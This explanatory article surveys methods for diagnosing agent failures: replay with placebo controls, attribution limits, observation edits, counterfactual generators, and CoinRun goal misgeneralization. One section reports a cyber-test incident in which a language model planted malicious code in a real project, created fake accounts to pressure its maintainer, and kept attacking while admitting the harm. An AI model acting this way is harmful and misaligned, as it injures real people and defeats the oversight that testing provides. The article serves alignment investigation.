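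5. Restore the same moment, execute the agent's original action instead, and again let the agent continue five times. This is the placebo.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

The placebo is necessary because the agents act partly at random and may succeed on a second try. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that rarely turned into successes when the agent restarted from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. Even so, when they restarted these failed runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for these recoveries.

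Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models tested on 62 failures, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. The weakest model raised it by 32.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may combine several independent mistakes.

In one experiment relevant to the habit of examining the last timestep, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it could choose which step to replace, but only 28.1 when it had to replace the final action. Still, the final step was sometimes the right one. When models chose it themselves, 90 percent of the continuations succeeded, mostly because the run was missing only one action at the end.

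Changing neighbouring steps could have opposite effects. In one 44-step run, the agent had failed to send a customer a correct email. Most models replaced the email at step 43, and with the best replacements all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original amount.

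GPT-6.1 Sol's chosen steps came on average 80 percent of the way through the run, whereas the decisive steps in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* came at a median of 28 percent. The tasks differ, and so does the kind of step being sought. Canale and Soulis reward any effective repair, which they say need not address the root cause. In their example, an agent skips the company's policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either reading the document or correcting the refund would repair the run. Similarly, either braking before the wet bend or steering differently during the slide might have prevented the crash. A successful replacement therefore shows that an action could have changed the outcome, but not that it was the only or earliest action that could have.

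### Choosing where to restart a failed drive

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, published in September 2026, applied continued replay to simulated driving in order to improve a policy after its main training. For each failed drive, their program has to choose a moment to restart from. It takes the highest value estimate in a window before the failure, V_max, and the estimate at the failure, V_f, and computes

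threshold = V_max − ρ × (V_max − V_f)

They set ρ to 0.5, which puts the threshold halfway between the values before and after the drop. If the value fell from 6 to 0, the threshold is 3, and the program restarts from the latest stored moment with a value of at least 3. The window runs from 0.5 to 6 seconds before the failure.

From that moment, the policy tries the task again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react to it. The program accepts a retry only if the car completes its task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident. It then repeats the successful style with new random numbers and trains the policy to imitate the retries that succeed again.

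Wei and colleagues compared this rule with restarting at fixed distances before the failure:

| Restart point | Driving score after training (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 second before failure | 62.8 |
| 3 seconds before failure | 65.2 |
| 5 seconds before failure | 64.6 |
| Chosen by the critic | 66.6 |

The policy scored 58.5 before this extra training. The results support using the critic to narrow the search, but the advantage over a fixed three seconds is small. The scores also measure how well the policy drove after the training, so they don't show whether the program found the decisive decision. Each retry changed the driving style from the restart onwards rather than a single action, and in most of the original failures the car waited too long and ran out of time. For a crash, an investigator could use the same rule to choose a starting point and then test individual actions around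 it.

### What replay requires

Continued replay requires an environment that the investigator can restore, including the internal state of every agent in it. Records that restore only the policy are not enough, because the other road users must also be able to react. A simulated van that only follows its recorded path may drive into a car that has braked in time.

Nobody can restore a real road exactly, so ReplayRCA's check of every observation against the record has no equivalent there. The placebo can partly take its place. Suppose the reconstructed mountain road leads to a crash in 95 of 100 runs with the original action and in 10 of 100 with braking. Braking then reduces the simulated risk by 85 percentage points. If the original action instead leads to a crash in only 8 of 100 runs, either the reconstruction lacks something important or the real crash was bad luck, and no replacement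 action can reduce the simulated risk by more than 8 points.

Five continuations per action are too few for analyzing a single accident. If an action and its replacement both succeed half the time, the difference between their measured success rates over five continuations each has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 32 percentage points. With 100 continuations each, it is about 7 points. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over 62 failures.

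Using the same random numbers in every retry can reduce the differences due to chance. If a policy assigns a probability of 0.67 to keeping speed, 0.24 to braking and 0.09 to swerving, the program can draw a number between 0 and 1 and keep speed if the number is below 0.67, brake if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and swerve if it is higher. Wei and colleagues used the same draws in every retry from a given moment. When they checked the selected retries by repeating them with new draws, 12 percent failed. An investigator who tries many replacements and reports the best one should therefore test it again with new random numbers.

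Testing the original action and two alternatives at each of 60 timesteps, with 100 runs per action, takes 18,000 simulated drives. An investigator can use falls in value, advantages or learned importance to narrow the tests to a few timesteps. They should also test some timesteps that these methods ranked low, since all of them can miss a mistake the policy makes habitually.

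## Changing the observation and running the policy again

Finding the decisive timestep does not show which signals the action there depended on, and Integrated Gradients (IG) shares show this only partly. In the case of the false radar echo (r) and the false camera detection (c), each signal had a share of 0.5, but removing either one alone leaves the braking score, min(1, r + c), at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

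Two other policies would get exactly the same shares from the baseline (0, 0) and respond differently:

| Braking score | IG shares | Both signals | Radar removed | Camera removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, r + c) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (r + c) / 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ReLU(r + c − 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either signal is enough for the first policy, while the third needs both. An investigator can tell the policies apart with four runs, one for each combination of signals, and a single number sums up the difference:

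interaction = F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) − F(1, 0) + F(0, 0)

The result is −1 for the first policy, where the signals duplicate each other; 0 for the second, where they add up; and 1 for the third.

Duplicate signals can mislead a court. Under a common legal test, something counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. If an expert removes one signal at a time from the first policy's observation, the car still brakes, so neither sensor seems to have caused the braking. The expert should therefore also start from an empty observation, with neither signal, and add them one at a time. This shows whether each signal was sufficient for the braking, while removal shows only whether it was necessary. For 20 signals, removing and adding each one takes 40 runs, and removing every pair takes another 190.

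### A theorem about predicting responses from shares

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such ambiguity is general. Their theorem concerns someone who has only the attributions and wants to predict how the output responds when one input changes within some range around its recorded value. It has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means here that if the output is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's share depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both qualify.
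- The input can vary continuously around its recorded value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The networks under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a few straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for any behaviour that itself consists of straight pieces.

Suppose the investigator uses the shares to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the braking score rises or that it falls as an obstacle comes closer. Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of accepting the second when that one is true, each for the least favourable network. Then

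specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No rule for interpreting the shares comes with a better guarantee than the coin.

The proof is by construction and can be shown with one distance sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 20 metres and the baseline is 60 metres, which represents a clear road. If the braking score F depends only on the distance, completeness fixes the sensor's share at F(20) − F(60). Linearity ensures that this remains true if the network has other inputs that do not affect the score. The share therefore depends only on the scores at 20 and 60 metres.

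Three policies can all have a score of 1 at 20 metres and 0 at 60 metres but behave differently near 20 metres. Between 18 and 22 metres, the first policy's score falls from 1.2 to 0.8, the second's rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the third's stays at 1. Each score then falls in a straight line to 0 at 60 metres. Distance gets a share of 1 in all three policies, although the second becomes less inclined to brake as the obstacle approaches from 22 to 18 metres. If the first policy's score at 60 metres were 1 instead of 0, the share for distance would drop to 0, but the policy would still respond to an obstacle at 20 metres exactly as before. Because the baseline score can be set without changing the behaviour near 20 metres, any local behaviour can be paired with any share. So for any two hypotheses about local behaviour, there are two networks with the same share, one for each hypothesis, and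 a rule that receives only the share must treat them alike.

A positive share does not mean that raising the input raises the output, and the policy may still use an input whose share is zero.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. First, they calculate that for curves of the form ax^n − x, where a is random, the sign of the share contradicts the slope in between 25 and 50 percent of cases for a certain range of baselines. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range, and checked whether attributions predicted the response. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tables of data, but none beat guessing on images.

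The image result is of limited use to an investigator because each test changed a single pixel, while accidents usually depend on whole objects. The networks also learned from fixed datasets, not by reinforcement learning. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that ordinary training removes the problem. Unlike IG, the plain gradient is guaranteed to predict the effect of sufficiently small changes correctly, but replacing a wet road with a dry one is too large a change for that guarantee to apply.

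The theorem covers only rules that use the shares, so it does not apply to running the policy again. If the investigator feeds in a reading of 22 metres, the three policies return 0.8, 1.2 and 1, which removes the ambiguity. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend defining the question first and then querying the model many times. Testing twenty readings takes twenty forward passes, which is less computation than a typical IG calculation.

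The results hold only for the observations the investigator tried. A policy could behave differently at 21.5 metres than at 21 or 22. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since six sensors with ten possible readings each allow a million observations. Attributions are useful here because they can suggest what to test first.

### The edit-and-replay procedure

A suggestion from a saliency map has to become a claim that a test could refute. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from papers that used saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. Some claims could not have failed any test. One stated that a game agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show otherwise. They propose a fixed pattern for such claims:

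{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

Suppose the saliency map for timestep 40 on the mountain road highlights a bright reflection of the sky on the wet surface. "The policy was confused by the reflection" is as untestable as the claim about the diver. In the proposed pattern, the hypothesis would be that the reflection is salient because the policy has learned to treat bright surfaces as dry, and therefore keeps its speed on them. It predicts that the policy will favour braking if the same stretch of road looks dull and wet. An investigator can test this in six steps:

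1. Write down the hypothesis, the edit and the result that would refute it. Here, the hypothesis fails if the probability of braking stays below 0.5.
2. Run the policy on the unedited observation and confirm that it gives the logged probabilities, such as 0.24 for braking.
3. Replace the reflection with dull wet asphalt in every input that contains it.
4. Run a single-decision replay and record the probabilities of all the actions.
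5. Repeat the replay with control edits of equal size elsewhere in the image.
6. If the prediction held, restore the environment and run continued replays with and without the edit.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the policy receives four frames at once, the reflection may be in all of them, and editing only the newest creates a flicker that no camera would record. If the policy has an internal state, the investigator has to feed in edited frames from the moment the reflection came into view. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would work poorly on policies with memory, because such policies can retain information from earlier edits. Each test should therefore start from the same stored internal state.

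The control edits in step 5 are necessary because retouching an image also adds edges and textures, and the policy may respond to those. Suppose retouching the reflection raises the probability of braking from 0.24 to 0.58. The investigator then retouches 19 other patches of the same size, changing the pixels by the same average amount. If the probability stays between 0.20 and 0.30 after those edits, the reflection itself probably mattered. If several of them also raise it above 0.5, the policy is responding to retouching in general. If the location didn't matter, the reflection would have the largest effect of the 20 patches only one time in 20. Some of the controls should lie on the road, since comparing the reflection only with patches of sky would be too easy a test.

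If the policy's output does not change, the result is harder to interpret. The prediction has failed, but the reflection may still have influenced the policy, because a second signal could carry the same information, as the radar and camera duplicated each other. Before ruling the reflection out, the investigator should remove it together with the next most highlighted region.

A clear change at step 4 concerns only one decision. With a braking probability of 0.58, the policy still chooses another action 42 percent of the time, and braking might come too late to prevent the crash. Continuing the replay over many runs shows whether the edit changes the crash rate, with the unedited replays as the control, much as in tests that replace an action. The edit has to persist through these runs, or the reflection will return at timestep 41.

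### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand edits

A simulator may offer a simpler edit, which is to switch the weather from wet to dry. This would remove the reflection, but it would also give the tyres more grip. If the car then stayed on the road, the investigator could not tell whether the policy had chosen better or the physics had been kinder. Atrey and colleagues sort edits into three classes according to what else they change:

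| Class | Pixels | State of the game or world | Concepts under study | Example on the mountain road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | unchanged | unchanged | adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | unchanged | shifting the reflection slightly along the same bend |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | switching the simulator to dry weather |

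Distortion edits, such as the blurring and masking that many saliency methods use, can show that the output is sensitive to certain pixels. But the resulting image, like many points on an IG path, may be one that the game or camera could never produce. If a grey rectangle over the reflection makes the policy brake, the cause may be the missing reflection or the rectangle itself.

If the hypothesis is correct, a semantics-preserving edit should leave the policy's action roughly unchanged. A policy that keeps its speed because the surface is bright should still do so when the bright patch is half a metre further along. A large change in the action would count against the hypothesis and suggest that the policy responds to something tied to a particular location in the image.

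A fat-hand edit is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things. The term comes from causal modelling and suggests a hand too big to press a single key. Atrey and colleagues give the example of teleporting a game character to a new position, which changes the character's distance from every other object.

An edit's class depends on the question being asked. Mirroring the camera image turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand bend, which preserves everything relevant to whether the policy slows down for bends. The same edit is fat-handed for a question about oncoming traffic, because it moves the van to the wrong side of the road. The scheme has no separate class for the edit an investigator most wants, which changes the suspected signal and nothing else relevant. Repainting the reflection as dull asphalt comes close, provided the result looks like a frame the camera could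 have recorded.

Atrey and colleagues avoid unrealistic images by editing the game's state and rendering the frame from it. After watching episodes alongside saliency maps, they formed three hypotheses about what game-playing agents had learned. They tested these in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose objects researchers can move. For an accident on a real road, the equivalent is a simulator that can change a surface's appearance and grip separately. Atrey and colleagues note that when the state can't be edited, researchers can make some of the same changes by manipulating pixels, with more effort.

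### Programs that search for the edit

Editing an observation by hand tests only the signals that the investigator already suspects. A program can search for an observation that would have changed the action. An unconstrained search for the smallest change to an image tends to find noise too faint for people to see, which explains little. Counterfactual generators therefore restrict the search to observations that look realistic or that the agent could reach.

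In 2019 Matthew Olson and colleagues introduced a way to generate altered game images for Atari agents. They trained one network to compress each game image while discarding information about the action the agent would choose, and another to redraw the image from the compressed version and a set of action probabilities. Given different probabilities, the second network draws a similar image meant to suit a different action. The investigator then has to run the policy on the new image to confirm that the action changes.

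*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares two later approaches. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, needs only a dataset of the agent's experience. It groups the observations by the action the agent took and trains a generator to translate an observation from one group to another. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated observations from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce realistic results. In the mountain road example, the generator would turn a frame in which the policy kept its speed into a similar one from the braking group. The method does not take into account how one situation leads to the next, so it does not guarantee that the car could ever have encountered that frame.

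RACCER searches instead among situations that the agent can reach through its own actions, which requires access to the environment. It favours situations that

- lie only a few actions away (reachability),
- result from a path the policy would be likely to take (fidelity), and
- follow reliably from those actions even if the environment is partly random (stochastic uncertainty).

The original RACCER explores possible sequences of actions with a tree search. RACCER-Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects whole sequences, to find future situations in which the policy would decide differently. RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm but goes back a few timesteps and looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision now.

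Rewind is the closest match to an accident investigation. It might show that if the car had slowed at timestep 34, it would have reached the bend at a lower speed and the policy would have braked at timestep 40. But slowing earlier would slightly change everything in the observation, including speed, position and the view of the road. This makes it a fat-hand edit, which changes too many things at once to test a single signal. Because the search favors likely paths, it can also miss a precaution that a careful driver would have taken but this policy almost never takes.

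Gajcin and colleagues compared the methods on CitiBikes, a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system with five stations. At each timestep, the policy receives 38 numbers, such as the stock at each station and the weather, and chooses how many bikes to move from one station to another. They selected 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most, and asked each method for a similar situation with a different action:

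| Method | Training beforehand | Time per counterfactual | Inputs changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 s | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER (tree search) | none | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

Every method found a counterfactual for 99 percent of the situations. This was easy because any different action counted, presumably even moving four bikes instead of five. A counterfactual counted as plausible as long as its numbers stayed within the stations' capacity. The RACCER methods were almost certain to pass this check because their situations come from the simulator. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, and Gajcin and colleagues had to adapt it to lists of numbers, so its results may not reflect how well it works on camera frames.

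Three minutes per counterfactual is acceptable after an accident, but the number of changed inputs is a more serious problem. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 inputs on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. Such a counterfactual proves that the policy would have acted differently in some other situation, but it doesn't show which of the changes mattered. An investigator could restore the original values one at a time and keep each restoration that preserves the new action. This leaves a shorter list of changes, none of which can be undone alone without losing the new action. Restoring the values in a different order may produce a different list.

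### Replaying an incident with changed facts

Some edits are easier with language-model agents, because their observations and much of their memory are text. The most thorough public example concerns an incident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the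 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. This suggests a testable hypothesis. If the model attacked because it lacked evidence that the people were real, supplying that evidence should stop the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with edited replays. During long tasks, a program periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary, from which the agent continues. They produced such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50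 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. The added facts had clearly reached the network, because they changed its answers, but they did not change its actions. An investigator who had only questioned the model would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

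This makes it less likely that the model simply lacked evidence, but it does not show that the talk of simulation was irrelevant. While attacking, the model often still reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

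A direct instruction had a larger effect than the facts. The model attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 31 percent. Attributing the drop to the instruction's content would require a comparison with a control edit, such as an equally long and emphatic section forbidding something irrelevant.

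Anthropic's own replays suggest that timing matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut the rate at which the model started it from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5 percent. Anthropic calls the effect momentum and attributes it to the model's own progress notes, which made the chosen approach look already validated. An investigator who edited only the late observations would have concluded that warnings had almost no effect.

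Anthropic also kept the recorded situation fixed and changed the policy. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models, starting from the same point in the transcript, began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of runs. The situation alone therefore does not account for the 83 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same inconsistency between answers and actions in five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. But when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed a clear gap.

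In replays of this kind, the agent may respond to signs that it is in a simulation, a weakness that replays of a driving policy share to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised too often that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyse, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain the improvement.

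## Failures traced step by step in the game CoinRun

The fullest early use of Integrated Gradients (IG) to study a policy's failures was in the video game CoinRun. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues trained a network to play the game, used attributions to look for the causes of its rare failures, and edited its weights to check some of their findings. A year later another team moved the game's coin, and the same network ran past it, although the attributions had marked the coin as favorable.

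### The game and the network

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps from left to right, past moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws, to a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, and the discount factor is 0.999 per timestep, so the value function estimates the slightly discounted probability of finishing the level.

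The policy receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels per timestep and has no memory. A still image doesn't show movement, so the game paints the character's horizontal and vertical speed into the top left corner as two grey squares. Five convolutional layers and two further layers turn the image into nine action scores and a value estimate. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every position and outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records where one pattern appears in the image. Hilton and colleagues used five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated the object detectors in the third layer.

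### Attribution from a hidden layer

An attribution to pixels shows where in the image the important signals were, but not what the network detected there. Hilton and colleagues therefore divided the value estimate among the activations of the third convolutional layer. They wrote the value estimate as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A turns the image x into that layer's activations and F turns those activations into the value estimate. They applied IG to F with a baseline of zero activation, so each activation's share is the activation multiplied by the average slope of the value estimate with respect to it.

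Completeness means that the shares add up to V(x) − F(0), and F(0) was about the same size as the average value estimate. The shares therefore describe what made a situation look better or worse than usual. Hilton and colleagues call positive shares "good news" and negative shares "bad news".

The CoinRun analysis used only ten points on the integration path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, so anyone repeating it after a real accident should use more.

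Each share belongs to one of 32 channels at one position in the image. To get from channels to objects, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones:

1. Sample a few thousand frames from the game and compute the shares for each.
2. Arrange the shares in a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF cannot handle negative numbers, so the negative shares go into separate rows without their minus signs.
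3. Factorize the table into W × H. Each row of H describes a group of channels that tend to receive credit together, and W gives the amount of each group at each position.
4. Find the image patches to which each group responds most strongly, and name the group after what they show.

Most groups were close to a single channel. Their names, which included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left", are less exact than they look. The coin group also responded to the speed square in the corner when it was white, which means that the character is running right at full speed. Hilton later pointed out that another group, "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", often responded to platforms without a buzzsaw, although all of its example patches contained a buzzsaw.

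### Three failures

The trained policy failed on about 1 in 200 levels. Hilton and colleagues examined a few of these failures and published three, which they describe as cherry-picked.

In one failure, the character was in mid-air when an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The policy steered too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late for the policy to avoid a collision.

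In another failure, the character was standing on a box and the policy chose "down". Choosing "down" immediately after "up" cancels a jump, and Hilton and colleagues interpret this as a way of delaying the jump. But "down" also makes the character step off a box, and there was an enemy underneath.

In the third failure, the character jumped towards a platform that dropped below the edge of the image mid-jump. The policy then did not steer far enough right to land on it.

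Hilton and colleagues trace many such failures to the policy's lack of memory. The policy chooses each action from the current image alone, so it cannot account for a buzzsaw that was visible a moment ago. They add that unlucky random draws from the action probabilities often contributed.

These explanations are plausible, but they probably don't rest on attribution alone. A hidden buzzsaw receives no attribution because it isn't in the image, and someone who knew that the policy had no memory might have reached the same conclusion from the video. Researchers could test that conclusion by replaying the single decision with the enemy removed from the recorded frame, so that the buzzsaw is visible, and checking whether the probability of steering right falls. Three selected cases can't show how common each cause is.

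### Two misperceptions

Attribution helped more with the search for errors in the value function. Hilton and colleagues looked for timesteps with an unusually high or low generalized advantage estimate, which is a weighted sum of the advantages at that timestep and later ones.

At one such point, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single timestep. With no reward, the advantage was 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.95, or about 0.03, for the step into that frame and about −0.03 for the step out of it. A graph of the value would show the spike but not its cause. Attribution traced the rise to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall and had activated the coin group.

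At another point the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent, again for one timestep. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the buzzsaw group responded to it. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution was on the character.

Hilton and colleagues call these two errors hallucinations. Neither lasted long enough to affect the character's behaviour, so they explain a wrong forecast rather than an accident.

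The attributions for the second frame were also hard to interpret. Most groups received large positive and large negative shares at the same time, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. A significant part of the attribution belonged to none of the groups, perhaps because NMF weights every frame equally, so rare frames have little influence on the groups. This matters for investigations because the frames just before an accident are likely to be rare.

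Even ordinary frames had shares with unexpected signs. In one, the buzzsaw group received a positive share at one position and a negative share right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens because some things tend to appear together. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three would produce about equally good forecasts but very different attributions.

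### Checking the features by editing the weights

To find out whether the groups affected behaviour, Hilton and colleagues made the policy partly blind to two of them. If a is the list of 32 activations at one position and v is the list of numbers that describes a group, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it effectively received

a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) × v

This removes the part of the activations that lies in the group's direction and keeps the rest. Since most groups were nearly single channels, the edit came close to disconnecting one channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that ended in each kind of failure:

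| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw group removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw group made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. Removing the other group mainly increased collisions with enemies moving left. The smaller rise for enemies moving right may be due to enemies that turned around.

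This test is the strongest evidence in the study because it measures what the policy did. Hilton and colleagues had chosen the groups by how much they contributed to the value estimate, and removing them changed the actions, so the policy and the value estimate relied on some of the same features in this network. The test supports a general statement about how the policy avoids buzzsaws, but it doesn't confirm the explanation of any of the three failures.

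As the last row shows, making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.4, or 39 percent as much. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50 percent without damaging other abilities. The policy therefore had ways of detecting buzzsaws outside the buzzsaw group, which the attributions had not revealed.

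### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found it much harder to identify meaningful features in the other four convolutional layers than in the third, which detects objects. The level generator also randomizes the layout of objects. This match led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if its training situations vary enough at that level, and rarely does otherwise. A network trained on a few fixed game levels can memorize them without learning to detect buzzsaws in general.

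To test this, they trained two networks for each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers judged how often each network's eight groups focused consistently on the same kind of object and received sensible shares. The averages were:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
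| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized the time remaining. The groups in this network focused on irrelevant background objects.

The judgements were noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 percent interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from the value curves, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

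Later work on related games has had mixed results. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identified eleven channels that track the goal's location in a maze, and partly controlled the policy by modifying them. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis, used the same five-layer design for a maze with three keys and a gem, but found no such specialization in the later convolutional layers. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths, although the network had trained on an unlimited supply of random levels. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating mixed features, gave the same result. An NMF group in such a network could not be named after a single object.

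In those mazes, the policy always had to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. When the researchers removed all the locks, it still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end.

### The same network with the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in unfamiliar situations the policy keeps its skills but acts as if it had been trained for a different reward.

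Jack Koch and other members of the team also ran the network that Hilton and colleagues had published. It behaved the same way, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

This is consistent with the earlier attributions. On ordinary levels, a visible coin means the end is close, so the value function can use it to predict reward accurately. But the value function does not choose the actions, and a policy that always heads right will collect the coin on these levels even if it ignores the coin.

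Langosco and colleagues found in two experiments on their own network that the value function and the policy can diverge. They first compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the character reached it, the policy kept moving the character right, through the wall. An investigator who had inferred the policy's goal from the value function would have expected the character to stop at the wall.

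The researchers also used plain gradients to draw saliency maps for the value estimate. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the positive and negative signs were often confusing, and buzzsaws, which are hazards, sometimes appeared as positive. They concluded that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin. Comparing images with and without the coin gave a much clearer answer.

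### Hilton's reply

Koch's team had also applied the 2020 attribution tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Several groups now responded to coins, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive.

Hilton agreed that the behaviour was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several confounds in the attribution analysis. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the grey speed squares. The images therefore differed from the training images in two ways at once, which Atrey and colleagues would call a fat-hand edit.

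The team had also used the new levels to form the groups as well as to compute the shares, so the old coin channel might still have received a positive share that was too small for NMF to form a separate group for it. Keeping the groups from the ordinary levels and recomputing only the shares would show whether it did.

Even a real fall in the coin's share could have two causes, because a share is an activation multiplied by an average slope. Suppose the coin channel has an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.01, so its share is 0.02. The share halves if the activation drops to 1, meaning the detector responds less to a coin in an unusual place. It also halves if the slope drops to 0.005, meaning the rest of the network makes less use of the detector. Hilton expected a mixture of both, and an investigator can check by recording the activation and the slope separately.

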